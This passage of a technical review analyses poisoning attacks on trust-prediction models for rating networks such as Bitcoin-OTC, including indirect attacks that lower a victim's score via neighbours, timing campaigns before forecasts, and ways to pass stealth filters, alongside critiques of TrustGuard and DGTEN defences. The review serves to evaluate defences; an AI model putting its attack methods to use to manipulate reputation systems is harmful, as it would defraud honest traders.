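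Before scoring the candidates, the attacker discards those that would make the network look unusual. In many social networks, a few people have very many connections and most have few. This pattern is called a power law, and the number of people with $k$ connections is roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. Zhao and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether a single exponent $\alpha$ fits both the original and altered networks nearly as well as a separate exponent for each. If it does, the test gives no evidence that the attack changed the degree distribution.

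TPoison's filter is a narrow test of stealth because it checks only the number of connections, not the ratings people gave each other. Balance-attack would pass it automatically, since flipping a rating's sign leaves everyone's degree unchanged, even though the attack destroys nearly all of the network's balance. A defender could also look at the levels of the ratings or when they arrived, which the filter doesn't check.

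With a budget of 20%, the calculated ratings reduced Guardian's accuracy from 73.0% to 60.4% on Advogato, from 87.3% to 64.5% on PGP, and from 89.8% to 76.0% on Bitcoin-OTC. Random false ratings at the same budget reduced it to 70.5%, 80.0% and 82.4%. On PGP, calculated ratings with a budget of 5% lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, and increasing the budget to 20% lowered it by only another 4.3.

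The small differences in these results are not reliable. An attack that created random ratings between well-connected people on Advogato raised Guardian's accuracy from 73.0% to 74.7%. False ratings are unlikely to have improved the model, so the score probably varies by a point or two between training runs. Random ratings at a 5% budget lowered Guardian's score on Advogato by one point, which is within that variation, so any estimate of how many times more harm the calculated attack did there is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also relied on accuracy and weighted F1, which can hide failures on the rare labels.

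The newest of these attacks, *T-Attack* (Wen, Jiang and He, 2026), appeared in the same journal in May 2026. It uses a surrogate that is built much like Guardian and predicts trust almost as well (an F1 of 0.719 against 0.733 on Advogato). The attack has two components.

One component changes existing ratings. For a pair of people with no direct link, such as Ana and Chloe, it finds the shortest chains of ratings from one to the other. It then uses the surrogate's gradients to choose the chain where changing the last rating, the one Chloe received, would matter most. It replaces that rating with the level to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. As in the older path-based models, changing the last rating can affect everyone whose chain to Chloe ends with it.

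The other component changes each participant's features, a list of 128 numbers that an embedding method calculates from the network's structure before the trust model runs. A small neural network perturbs these lists while keeping them close to the originals.

Together, the rating and feature changes reduced Guardian's F1 on Advogato from 0.733 to 0.586 with 5% of the ratings altered, while random changes reduced it to 0.694. The feature changes, which don't count toward the 5% limit, did more damage on their own (an F1 of 0.617) than the rating changes did (0.642). Anyone with an account can file a rating, but changing the features requires access to the operator's computers, and an attacker with that access could probably edit the predictions directly.

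Only the result for rating changes alone applies to poisoned histories, and it is much weaker. On PGP, calculated rating changes reduced Guardian's F1 to 0.813, hardly lower than the 0.821 under random changes. They did slightly less harm to GATrust on the same dataset than random changes did.

Rating changes alone also did no better than existing attacks that choose which links to add or remove. One of these, Grab, gives its added links random trust levels. It lowered Guardian's F1 to 0.628 on Advogato and 0.773 on PGP. On both datasets, it harmed Guardian and GATrust more than the calculated rating changes did. Choosing whom to connect can apparently matter more than choosing which false rating to give. This is a problem for operators because new ratings are the one thing that ordinary accounts can supply.

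Wen and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the target models on the altered ratings. If they didn't, their results concern evasion rather than poisoning. They also write that no earlier work in this setting was available for comparison, and they leave out TPoison, although two of them co-wrote it.

### The same budget, side by side

The table below lists the comparisons at a budget of 5%. The last column divides the loss from calculated changes by the loss from random ones, so a value of 1 means both did equal harm. The T-Attack figures cover only rating changes.

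| Attack | Target model | Dataset | F1 with no attack | Random | Calculated | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance-attack | RSGNN | Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.684 | 0.632 | 0.565 | 2.3 |
| Balance-attack | RSGNN | Bitcoin-OTC | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.657 | 3.0 |
| Balance-attack | RSGNN | Slashdot | 0.699 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 1.4 |
| Balance-attack | RSGNN | Epinions | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.674 | 5.2 |
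| TPoison | Guardian | Advogato | 0.729 | 0.719 | 0.678 | 5.1 |
| TPoison | Guardian | PGP | 0.873 | 0.839 | 0.672 | 5.9 |
| TPoison | Guardian | Bitcoin-OTC | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.757 | 7.3 |
| T-Attack | Guardian | Advogato | 0.733 | 0.694 | 0.642 | 2.3 |
| T-Attack | Guardian | PGP | 0.864 | 0.821 | 0.813 | 1.2 |
| T-Attack | GATrust | Advogato | 0.746 | 0.712 | 0.692 | 1.6 |
| T-Attack | GATrust | PGP | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.9 |

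The balance-attack rows use macro-F1 and the TPoison rows use weighted F1, so scores can only be compared within a row. The two PGP datasets also differ. Zhao and colleagues used a version with about 10,700 participants, while T-Attack's has 38,546.

Some of the ratios are high because random ratings did almost no harm. On Epinions, random flips lowered RSGNN's macro-F1 by only one point, and dividing by such a small number inflates the ratio. TPoison's ratio on PGP is high mainly because the calculated ratings lowered Guardian's F1 by 20 points. The absolute losses are more informative. Calculated changes to 5% of the ratings lowered F1 by 3 to 20 points, and in most rows by 5 to 13.

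Calculation generally helps an attacker, but it's hard to say by how much for TrustGuard and DGTEN, the models this reference follows most closely, because none of these papers includes them as targets. The experiments in the table also test on a random 20% of the ratings, whereas TrustGuard and DGTEN predict later snapshots from earlier ones. A random split mixes the false ratings in time with the ratings that the model has to predict. An attacker on a live market has to damage predictions about future deals, and the changes that look most harmful on today's ratings may do less harm to predictions of next month's.

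### Lowering a score without rating the victim

A calculated attack can also reach a victim through other people. In *Unleashing the power of indirect attacks against trust prediction via preferential path*, Bu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study this for two non-neural reputation algorithms whose formulas are simple enough to show how the damage spreads.

The fairness-and-goodness algorithm gives everyone two scores. Goodness, $g(v)$, reflects how much others trust participant $v$. Fairness, $f(u)$, reflects how closely the ratings that $u$ gives agree with the goodness of the people who receive them. If $W(u,v)$ is the rating from $u$ to $v$ on a scale from −1 to 1, then

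$$g(v) = \frac{1}{|In(v)|}\sum_{u \in In(v)} f(u)\,W(u,v), \qquad f(u) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Out(u)|}\sum_{v \in Out(u)} \frac{|W(u,v) - g(v)|}{2},$$

where $In(v)$ is the set of people who rated $v$ and $Out(u)$ is the set of people whom $u$ rated. All scores start at 1, and the algorithm recalculates them in turn until they stop changing. It has some built-in resistance to lone liars, since a person whose ratings disagree with everyone else's loses fairness, and their ratings then count for less.

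The same mechanism can work against honest people. Suppose that Chloe and a newcomer, Finn, have each received a single rating, a +1 from Dev. All the scores are 1. Two attackers then give Finn a rating of −1 and don't rate Chloe. Finn's goodness falls, so Dev's rating of Finn looks mistaken and Dev's fairness drops. Dev's rating of Chloe then counts for less. When the calculation converges, Finn's goodness is −0.2 and Chloe's has fallen from 1 to 0.6, although nobody has given her a bad rating. The attackers and Dev all have a fairness of 0.6.

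Anyone who inspected Chloe's own ratings after this attack would find nothing wrong. A filter for suspicious distrust of the victim would also miss the attack, because the false ratings are on someone else's record.

Bu and colleagues worked out which positions in the network allow this. They considered all twelve ways to add a rating, in either direction, between an attacker and someone within two steps of the victim. In a simplified network with only one path between attacker and victim, just two of the twelve can change the victim's goodness, and they call these strong ties. One is the route through Finn, in which the attacker rates someone the victim's supporter has also rated. In the other, the supporter gives the attacker a rating that differs from the attacker's goodness. That route is harder to use because the attacker needs the supporter to submit the rating.

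The second algorithm, REV2, looks for fraudulent reviewers. It adds a reliability score, $r(u,v)$, for each individual rating. With the constants that Bu and colleagues use, the formulas are

$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{2}\left(f(u) + 1 - \frac{|W(u,v) - g(v)|}{2}\right),$$

$$g(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in In(v)} r(u,v)\,W(u,v) + \mu_g}{|In(v)| + 1}, \qquad f(u) = \frac{\sum_{v \in Out(u)} r(u,v) + \mu_f}{|Out(u)| + 1}.$$

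In REV2, a rating is reliable if it comes from a fair person and agrees with what others think of the recipient. The averages $\mu_g$ and $\mu_f$, taken over all participants, act like one extra ordinary rating for each person, so a newcomer with a single rating doesn't get an extreme score. Operators can rank people by fairness and investigate the lowest. A false rating of Finn changes the reliability of Dev's rating of Finn, then Dev's fairness, and then the reliability of every other rating Dev gave.

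The vicinage attack uses these routes. It lists the ratings that attackers could add near the victim, gives each a starting probability of 0.5, and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities until it can pick the best few. Bu and colleagues tested it on the two Bitcoin records. For REV2, they reversed the aim and had high-fairness accounts try to lift low-fairness accounts out of the bottom 10%, the group that the algorithm would treat as suspicious. The attackers know the algorithm and the whole network, and they already have good reputations.

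At equal budgets, the vicinage attack did better than ratings chosen at random from the same list. It also beat a brute-force method that measures each candidate's effect separately, although a repeated version of that method nearly caught up on REV2 using more computing time. Bu and colleagues present these results in graphs without giving the numbers in the text, so there is no ratio to compare with those in the table. The results contradict earlier work by Lizurej and colleagues, which concluded that indirect attacks on the fairness-and-goodness algorithm are ineffective.

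In these attacks, false praise blends in with real ratings better than false criticism does. Bu and colleagues checked how often real ratings violate status theory, which expects people to trust those of higher standing and distrust those of lower standing, using fairness as the measure of standing. Nearly half of the trust ratings in both Bitcoin datasets go from a fairer person to a less fair one, but only about 4% of the distrust ratings in Bitcoin-Alpha and 6% in Bitcoin-OTC go from a less fair person to a fairer one. A respected account's praise for a dubious one therefore resembles thousands of ordinary ratings, while a disreputable account's attack on a respected one stands out.

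Bu and colleagues tested only these two algorithms and left graph neural networks to future work. Guardian and TrustGuard also pass influence through intermediaries, over three rounds of message passing, so the indirect route exists in principle. But their weights are learned, so an attacker couldn't tell which positions are strong ties from the formulas alone and would have to find them by experiment, probably on a surrogate model.

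## Does down-weighting ratings between dissimilar participants protect the predictions?

TrustGuard and DGTEN both give a rating less weight when the two participants have dissimilar embeddings. In their own tests, this only partly protects the predictions. TrustGuard's defence raised MCC under attack by about 5% to 7%, and the false ratings kept more than half of the weight they had without it. DGTEN usually scores higher than TrustGuard under attack, but it also scores higher when there is no attack, and most of the reported attacks narrow its lead.

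### Where the idea comes from

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) is a defence of this kind for graph neural networks in general. It builds on earlier research finding that the most damaging attacks add links between nodes with different features and labels. These links are probably so damaging because a message from a very different node can change an embedding far more than a message from a similar one. Giving them little weight therefore weakens the most effective attacks.

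GNNGuard measures similarity with the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With $s_{uv}$ for the cosine between node $u$ and its neighbour $v$, the weights are

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_k s_{uk}} \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

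where $N$ is the number of neighbours with a non-zero cosine. The weight $\alpha_{uu}$ is the one the node gives to its own embedding.

GNNGuard then feeds each link's two weights, one from each end, into a small learned function and cuts the link if the result is below a threshold. The two weights can differ greatly because a link may be a large part of one node's neighbourhood and a small part of the other's. Cutting many links at once can make training unstable, so GNNGuard also blends each round's weights with the previous round's.

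Zhang and Zitnik report that GNNGuard beat three earlier defences by 15.3% on average across five graph neural networks and four datasets. The attacks altered the target's own links, its neighbours' links, or links throughout the graph. Altering the neighbours' links resembles the false ratings of Finn that lowered Chloe's score.

These experiments tested node classification, and the attacks changed the links. When nodes have their own features, adding a false link doesn't change those features, so they provide independent evidence about whether the link is plausible. The Bitcoin records have no such features. Wang and colleagues start TrustGuard with node2vec embeddings, which are 64 numbers for each participant calculated from the pattern of links. A false rating is also a link, so if node2vec runs on the poisoned record, each false rating makes the liar's and victim's embeddings more similar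 before the defence compares them. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they ran node2vec before or after adding the false ratings.

### What a homophily ratio of 0.9 means

The defence relies on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be alike. Homophily is often measured as the share of links that join nodes with the same label. Wang and colleagues report ratios of 0.90 for Bitcoin-OTC and 0.94 for Bitcoin-Alpha, well above the 0.7 threshold for high homophily that they take from *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*. Usman and Lee use the same two ratios to justify DGTEN's defence.

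Participants in these records have no labels, and Wang and colleagues report the ratios without naming the labels they used. To two decimals, the ratios equal the shares of trust ratings, which are 32,029 of 35,592 on Bitcoin-OTC and 22,650 of 24,186 on Bitcoin-Alpha. This could be a coincidence, but if they counted every trust rating as a link between similar participants, the ratios show only that most ratings are positive.

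The labels might instead have marked each participant as good or bad. A high ratio would then be unremarkable too, because the large majority of participants are good. If 95% of raters and 95% of the people they rated were good, and ratings were otherwise random, about 90.5% of the links would join people with the same label ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$).

*C-DeepTrust*, by another team, gives Wang and colleagues better evidence. It tested data from Epinions and found that similar users were more likely to trust each other. This supports the defence for trust ratings but raises a problem for distrust ratings. If people tend to trust those who resemble them, honest distrust should often come from dissimilar people, and the defence weakens those ratings too. Customers whom a trader has cheated may have little else in common with the trader. The weight depends on how similar the two people's embeddings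 are, so Eli's invented complaint and a justified one from the same account would get the same weight.

The problem would be worse in a market with separate roles. Nearly every honest rating on Yelp goes from a customer to a restaurant, and the two differ in almost everything a graph records about them. Zhang and Zitnik report a successful defence for graphs in which connected nodes are dissimilar. It compares nodes by their structural roles, meaning their positions in their local networks. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether TrustGuard would work on such a graph, and Usman and Lee list dependence on homophily as a limitation of DGTEN.

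### TrustGuard's four steps

TrustGuard calculates a robust coefficient for each rating, which replaces the equal weights in Guardian's average. The first step computes the cosine $s_{u,v}$ between the trustee $u$ and each rater $v$. The other three are

$$\hat r_{u \leftarrow v} = \frac{s_{u,v}}{\sum_k s_{u,k}}, \qquad \tilde r_{u \leftarrow v} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_{u \leftarrow v} < thr \\ \hat r_{u \leftarrow v} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad r_{u \leftarrow v} = \frac{\tilde r_{u \leftarrow v}}{\sum_k \tilde r_{u \leftarrow k}}.$$

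TrustGuard turns the cosines into shares that add up to 1, sets every share below the threshold $thr$ to 0, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again. It does the same for the people whom $u$ rated. It repeats the calculation in each round of message passing, using the embeddings from the previous round.

Suppose four people rated Chloe in one snapshot, and their cosines with her are 0.9 for Ben, 0.8 for Dev, 0.2 for Eli and 0.1 for Finn. Dividing each cosine by their sum, 2, gives shares of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 for Bitcoin-Alpha, which keeps only Ben and Dev. Dividing their shares by 0.85, the sum of the two, gives final coefficients of 0.53 and 0.47. Eli and Finn get no weight, whereas a plain average would have given them half of the total.

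For Bitcoin-OTC the threshold is 0.5. The largest share, Ben's, is only 0.45, so the third step removes all four raters and the fourth divides zero by zero. This happens because the threshold applies to shares, which add up to 1. At most two raters can reach 0.5, and two can do so only if each has exactly half. Four raters with a cosine of 0.9 would each have a share of 0.25, and even the lower threshold would remove all of them.

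If a person has only one rater, that rater's share of the weight is always 1, however dissimilar the two are. These equations therefore give no protection if the first rating a newcomer receives is a lie.

Negative cosines can reverse the weighting. If two raters have cosines of 0.2 and −0.6, the sum is −0.4 and their shares are −0.5 and 1.5, so the threshold removes the more similar rater and the less similar one gets all the weight. This can happen in the first round because node2vec embeddings contain negative numbers. It can't happen in later rounds if the model uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

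A model that followed the equations exactly could still work somewhat, since many participants have only one or two raters in a snapshot. But it would discard almost all the evidence about the busiest traders, so TrustGuard's code may differ from the printed equations. In GreatX, a code library with its own version of GNNGuard, the threshold applies to the cosine itself. Under that rule, a threshold of 0.5 would keep Ben and Dev and drop Eli and Finn, which is the desired result. TrustGuard's source code is on GitHub under the account Jieerbobo, and the line that applies the threshold would show which rule produced the published results.

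Wang and colleagues found that each dataset has a best threshold. They explain that a lower threshold leaves most malicious ratings in place, while a higher one also removes normal ratings.

### DGTEN's two similarities

DGTEN's defence, Robust Adaptive Ensemble Coefficient Analysis (RAECA), combines two measures of similarity. One is the cosine similarity plus 1, which ranges from 0 to 2. The other is the fuzzy Jaccard similarity, which compares two embeddings number by number and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. For the embeddings (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), this gives (0.3 + 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5.

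Jaccard similarity depends on the embeddings' magnitudes as well as their directions. The embeddings (0.6, 0.2) and (6, 2) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1.

RAECA sets each measure to 0 if it falls below a threshold. For the shifted cosine, the threshold is 1.4 on Bitcoin-OTC and 1.3 on Bitcoin-Alpha, equivalent to ordinary cosines of 0.4 and 0.3. For Jaccard similarity it is 0.05 on both. With $c$ for the shifted cosine and $j$ for the Jaccard similarity after this step, the fused score is

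$$S = \frac{c^2 + j^2}{c + j}.$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If one measure is 0, the fused score equals the other, so RAECA removes a rating only if both measures fail. With a Jaccard threshold as low as 0.05, many dissimilar raters will keep a small weight.

The last step turns the scores into weights. If $D$ raters of $u$ have a score above 0, the weights are

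$$\alpha_{u \leftarrow v} = \frac{S_{uv}}{\sum_k S_{uk}} \cdot \frac{D}{D+1}, \qquad \alpha_{u \leftarrow u} = \frac{1}{D+1}.$$

This is the same normalisation as in GNNGuard. The table below shows the weights that both defences give Chloe's four raters. The Jaccard similarities are made up, like the cosines.

| | Cosine | Coefficient in TrustGuard (threshold 0.3) | Jaccard | Fused score in DGTEN | Weight in DGTEN (Bitcoin-OTC thresholds) |
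|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.6 | 1.59 | 0.37 |
| Dev | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.36 |
| Eli | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Finn | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe herself | – | – | – | – | 0.25 |

Eli fails the cosine test but passes the Jaccard test, so he keeps 2% of the weight. Finn fails both, so he gets none. If all four had failed both tests, Chloe's weight on herself would have been 1, and her embedding would have come only from her earlier one. RAECA therefore avoids TrustGuard's division by zero.

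Oddly, the fusion formula can give a rating less weight when a second measure also shows similarity. With a shifted cosine of 1.6, the score is 1.6 if the Jaccard similarity is 0, but it falls to 2.6/1.8, or 1.44, if the Jaccard similarity is 0.2. Usman and Lee say that the formula rewards ratings with a strong signal in at least one measure. They call it a quadratic mean, though its usual name is the contraharmonic mean.

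The reason is that

$$S - c = \frac{j\,(j - c)}{c + j},$$

which is negative whenever $j$ lies between 0 and $c$. For embeddings without negative numbers, Jaccard similarity is at most 1, while any cosine that passes its test is at least 1.3. Passing the Jaccard test as well therefore always costs a rater some weight. Someone with exactly the same embedding as Chloe scores 1.67. Someone whose embedding points the same way but is 30 times as long fails the Jaccard test and scores 2. The practical effect is limited, because the reduction is never more than about 17%.

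Negative numbers can also distort DGTEN's similarity scores. For example, the embedding (1, −1) has a Jaccard similarity of 0 with itself because its numbers add up to 0. As in TrustGuard, this affects only the first round, since DGTEN applies ReLU after each round.

The normalisation also works against its stated purpose. Usman and Lee want to keep a large number of neighbours from outweighing a participant's own history, but the participant's weight on their own embedding falls from 1/2 with one rater to 1/10 with nine and 1/100 with 99. Without the factor $D$, it would stay at 1/2. False ratings can thus reduce this weight even when RAECA gives the ratings themselves almost no weight. If 12 liars who barely pass the Jaccard test join a victim's six honest raters, the victim's weight on their own embedding falls from 1/7 to 1/19, and most of the difference goes to raters who resemble the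 victim.

### The lies that stay in the training answers

Both defences act on the messages, but the model is also trained to predict each rating in the training data. Neither TrustGuard nor DGTEN multiplies the training loss by the robust coefficient. If Eli's false distrust is in the training data, the model is still trained to predict it, even when its weight in Chloe's embedding is 0.

The effect could be large for bad-mouthing, because both models penalize mistakes about the rarer label, distrust, more heavily. The attack makes distrust less rare, which reduces the extra penalty, but false distrust ratings still count for more than false trust ratings. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues found bad-mouthing more disruptive and harder to defend against than good-mouthing.

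Usman and Lee train DGTEN for 250 passes through the data and keep the version with the lowest training error. When the record is poisoned, a low training error also means that the model fits the false ratings well. One possible remedy is to reduce the penalty for mispredicting a suspicious rating along with the rating's weight, but neither paper tests this.

### What the defence recovers in TrustGuard

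To measure the benefit of down-weighting, Wang and colleagues compared TrustGuard under attack with an otherwise identical version that uses a plain average. They also calculated the mean coefficient of the false ratings on Bitcoin-OTC.

| Attack | Gain in MCC from the defence | Mean coefficient of a false rating, without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-mouthing | 6.85% | 0.249 | 0.147 |
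| Good-mouthing | 4.83% | 0.362 | 0.241 |
| On-off | 7.21% | – | – |

The gains are presumably relative, like the other improvements in the paper, so a gain of 6.85% on an MCC of 0.35 adds 0.024. Guardian and GATrust also did better under attack when Wang and colleagues added the same defence to them, so the defence doesn't depend on TrustGuard's design.

A percentage gain like this doesn't show how much of the damage the defence repaired. Suppose an attack lowers a model's MCC from 0.40 to 0.30. A 6.85% gain raises it to 0.32, which recovers about a fifth of the loss. If the attack had only lowered it to 0.37, the same percentage gain would raise it to 0.395 and recover most of the loss. Wang and colleagues plot the underlying scores in charts but give only the gains in the text.

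The experiment also lacks a control in which the defence is switched off on clean data. Giving more weight to similar raters might improve predictions even on a clean record, for instance because their opinions are more informative, and the control is needed to separate this effect from resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues ran such comparisons for other parts of TrustGuard but not for this one.

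The coefficients are more direct evidence. They are averaged over all the false ratings, so the total weight of those ratings fell by the same proportion as the mean, by 41% for bad-mouthing and 33% for good-mouthing. The defence clearly shifts weight away from false ratings. But if two-thirds of the ratings a victim received are false, as they would be for an average participant under this kind of attack, a 41% cut still leaves the false ratings with about 39% of the total weight.

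Protection could also be very uneven across false ratings, which the mean would not show. If TrustGuard did apply the 0.5 threshold to shares, every coefficient on Bitcoin-OTC would be 0, 1 or, in a tie, 1/2. The mean could then be 0.147 because about one false rating in seven had all the weight in its victim's embedding and the others had none.

High coefficients on false ratings also matter because Wang and colleagues propose showing coefficients to users as an explanation. They gave 20 people a small diagram in which two chains of ratings led to opposite conclusions about one participant. Without coefficients, 75% were unsure what to conclude. When the diagram also showed the robust coefficients and the weights on each snapshot, 90% correctly chose distrust because the numbers along that chain were generally larger. The example contained no attack, but the result suggests that people follow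 the larger numbers, which on a poisoned record would sometimes be attached to false ratings.

### How much DGTEN keeps under attack

Usman and Lee describe DGTEN's robustness mainly by the share of its clean performance that it keeps. The table lists their figures for the model with RAECA switched on.

| Dataset | Attack | Forecast | Share of clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-OTC | Good-mouthing and slow poisoning | next snapshot | about 94–98% |
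| Bitcoin-OTC | Good-mouthing | next three snapshots | 99% |
| Bitcoin-OTC | On-off | not stated | about 94% |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | Good-mouthing | next snapshot | 102.3% |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | Good-mouthing | next three snapshots | 102.9% |

Most of these figures are for attacks that add false praise, which Wang and colleagues found less harmful. Usman and Lee also tested bad-mouthing, but they report those results in charts and don't state in the text what share of its performance on clean data DGTEN kept. They describe the retained share as "performance" or "accuracy" but don't name the metric.

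On Bitcoin-Alpha, DGTEN did better with false ratings in the record than without them. Usman and Lee attribute this to the dataset's structure, which they describe as sparser than Bitcoin-OTC's, with a higher share of trust ratings. But Bitcoin-Alpha is the denser network. It has fewer ratings but also fewer participants, and about 0.17% of all possible ratings exist there, compared with 0.10% on Bitcoin-OTC.

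Other explanations are at least as plausible. If the score is MCC and starts near DGTEN's usual 0.405 for the next snapshot, a gain of 2.3% is only 0.009, about twice the standard deviation between runs on clean data. The false ratings also link people who were far apart in the network, and these links may carry useful information between parts that had little contact.

The cosine threshold may also have contributed, because Usman and Lee chose it by searching for the highest macro-F1 under attack. A threshold that suits an attacked record may be too strict for a clean one, which would lower the clean score and make the attacked score look better by comparison. Tuning the threshold under attack also makes the test easier than a real attack would be, because an operator has to set the threshold before knowing what the attackers will do, and the best value for one attack may be wrong for the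 next.

DGTEN includes the comparison on clean data that TrustGuard lacks. On Bitcoin-OTC without an attack, its MCC is 0.437 with RAECA and 0.431 without it. The difference is only half the standard deviation of 0.012 that Usman and Lee report for the full model, though they count it as support for RAECA. The other three scores in the comparison are also higher with RAECA, by 0.004 to 0.006. These results suggest that RAECA does no visible harm on clean data, even though it discards or weakens some honest ratings.

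RAECA's benefit is clearer under attack. On Bitcoin-Alpha, DGTEN scored up to 8.3% higher with RAECA than without it under the on-off attack. This is close to the 7.21% that Wang and colleagues report for on-off attacks on TrustGuard, although the two studies generate the false ratings differently.

### Does DGTEN lose less than TrustGuard?

Usman and Lee also compare the two models' scores under attack. DGTEN scored higher in every comparable test on Bitcoin-OTC and in five of six on Bitcoin-Alpha, and they present this as confirmation of its robustness. But a model can score higher under attack and still have lost more of its original score. For example, if one model falls from 0.50 to 0.42 and another from 0.40 to 0.38, the first still scores about 11% higher, but it has lost 16% of its score and the second only 5%.

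DGTEN is ahead of TrustGuard on clean data too, and RAECA explains little of that lead. Even without RAECA, its MCC of 0.431 on Bitcoin-OTC is 10.8% above TrustGuard's 0.389, compared with 12.34% for the full model. To judge robustness, the question is what happens to the lead when an attack begins. If DGTEN leads by $L$ on clean data and by $L'$ under attack, then

$$\frac{\text{share of its clean score that DGTEN keeps}}{\text{share of its clean score that TrustGuard keeps}} = \frac{1 + L'}{1 + L}.$$

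A result below 1 means that DGTEN lost a larger share of its score.

| Dataset and forecast | Attack | Lead on clean data | Lead under attack | Ratio of shares kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-OTC, next snapshot | Good-mouthing | 12.34% | 8.3% | 0.96 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, next snapshot | On-off | 12.34% | 11.2% | 0.99 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, next three | Bad-mouthing | 9.70% | 7.7% | 0.98 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, next three | On-off | 9.70% | 10.2% | 1.00 |
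| Bitcoin-Alpha, next snapshot | Bad-mouthing | 11.88% | 3.8% | 0.93 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha, next snapshot | On-off | 11.88% | 4.5% | 0.93 |

The ratio is below 1 in five of the six rows. On Bitcoin-OTC, the differences are small enough that they could be noise. On Bitcoin-Alpha, DGTEN loses about two-thirds of its lead under each attack. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that DGTEN is the better predictor and TrustGuard is slightly more robust.

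The clean and attacked leads may not be directly comparable, because they may describe different forecasts. The clean leads for the next snapshot are averages over eight forecasts with histories of different lengths. Wang and colleagues tested attacks with a single history of seven snapshots, and Usman and Lee don't say whether they did the same. If DGTEN's clean lead for the forecast from seven snapshots is only 5%, the attacks on Bitcoin-Alpha barely reduced it.

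The difference in attack methods is a further problem if Usman and Lee took TrustGuard's scores under attack from the TrustGuard paper, as they seem to have done with nearly all the clean baseline scores. The attacks on DGTEN were probably milder because their victims didn't all come from the test set, so DGTEN's lead under identical attacks could be even smaller.

The reported leads also vary within the DGTEN paper. The largest lead under on-off attacks is 10.23% in the abstract, but the results section lists 11.2% for the next snapshot and 10.2% for the next three.

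A fair comparison would fix both models' thresholds before the attack, train both models on the same poisoned records, and report each score beside the clean score for the same forecast.

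## Do time and context limit the damage?

Similarity filters remove only part of the influence of false ratings, so a model needs other evidence about the people those ratings target. That evidence can come from periods the attackers didn't touch, or from context, meaning the circumstances in which one person trusts another, such as the kind of product under review. Both kinds of evidence improve predictions on clean data, but it is less certain that they limit the damage from an attack. Newcomers, who have little history of any kind, usually lose the most accuracy.

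### How TrustGuard combines snapshots

TrustGuard computes one embedding per participant for each snapshot and merges them with attention. It first adds a learned list of numbers to each embedding to mark the snapshot's place in the sequence. With $h_i$ for the embedding from snapshot $i$ after this step, and $n$ for the last snapshot in the history, the calculation is

$$s_i = \frac{(W_Q h_n)^\top (W_K h_i)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad h = \sum_i \alpha_i W_V h_i,$$

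where $d$ is the length of an embedding and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned. The score $s_i$ measures how well snapshot $i$ matches the last snapshot, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. TrustGuard runs several copies of this calculation with different learned numbers and joins the results.

In a simplified example, each embedding is a single number, the learned matrices are all 1 and the position marks are ignored. Chloe has five snapshots. Honest ratings make her embedding 1 in four of them, and a bad-mouthing campaign makes it −1 in the other. A plain average would be 0.6.

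If the attackers struck in the second snapshot, the last one is clean. Each clean snapshot then scores 1 and gets a weight of 0.24, while the poisoned one scores −1 and gets a weight of 0.03. Chloe's final embedding is 0.93, so attention has removed most of the damage. If the attackers struck in the last snapshot, the scores are reversed. The poisoned snapshot gets a weight of 0.65, and her final embedding is −0.30, although four of her five periods were honest.

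A trained model can weaken or reverse this pattern because it learns the matrices and the position marks. But every score uses the last snapshot, so an attacker has good reason to act just before the forecast. The on-off attackers in TrustGuard's tests do this if they keep to their schedule.

### Dilution or a head start?

Wang and colleagues found that even under attack and without its filter, TrustGuard scored higher than Guardian and GATrust did on clean data. They suggest that dividing the record into snapshots weakens the attack, because false ratings in one or a few periods may not change the final embedding much.

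But TrustGuard was also more accurate before the attacks. On clean Bitcoin-OTC data, its MCC is 0.389 and Guardian's is 0.351, so it could lose almost 10% of its score and still match Guardian. On Bitcoin-Alpha, it could lose 9% and still match GATrust, which scored higher than Guardian there. The finding therefore shows that the attacks lowered TrustGuard's score by less than its lead, which could still be a substantial loss. These margins are approximate because the clean scores include the filter and cover more forecasts than the attack tests.

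Wang and colleagues also observe that TrustGuard's score generally fell less under attack than the other models' scores did. Comparing these drops gives better evidence than comparing final scores. It still doesn't isolate the effect of time, since TrustGuard differs from GATrust in more than its use of snapshots. The sizes of the drops also appear only in charts.

The static models are also missing from the test of the on-off attack, the attack for which timing matters most. Wang and colleagues treat it as applicable only to dynamic models, but a researcher could train a static model such as Guardian on a record in which the false ratings fall in alternate periods.

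How well dilution works depends on how the attackers spread their ratings. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of 12 false ratings against six honest ones, with Chloe as the victim. It counts honest ratings as 1 and false ones as −1, and compares the average of all her ratings with the average of her six snapshot averages. The last row adds a thinner campaign.

| Honest ratings | False ratings | Average of all ratings | Average of snapshot averages |
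|---|---|---|---|
| One in each snapshot | 12, all in one snapshot | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| One in each snapshot | 12, two in each snapshot | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Six in one snapshot | 5, one in each of the others | 0.09 | −0.67 |

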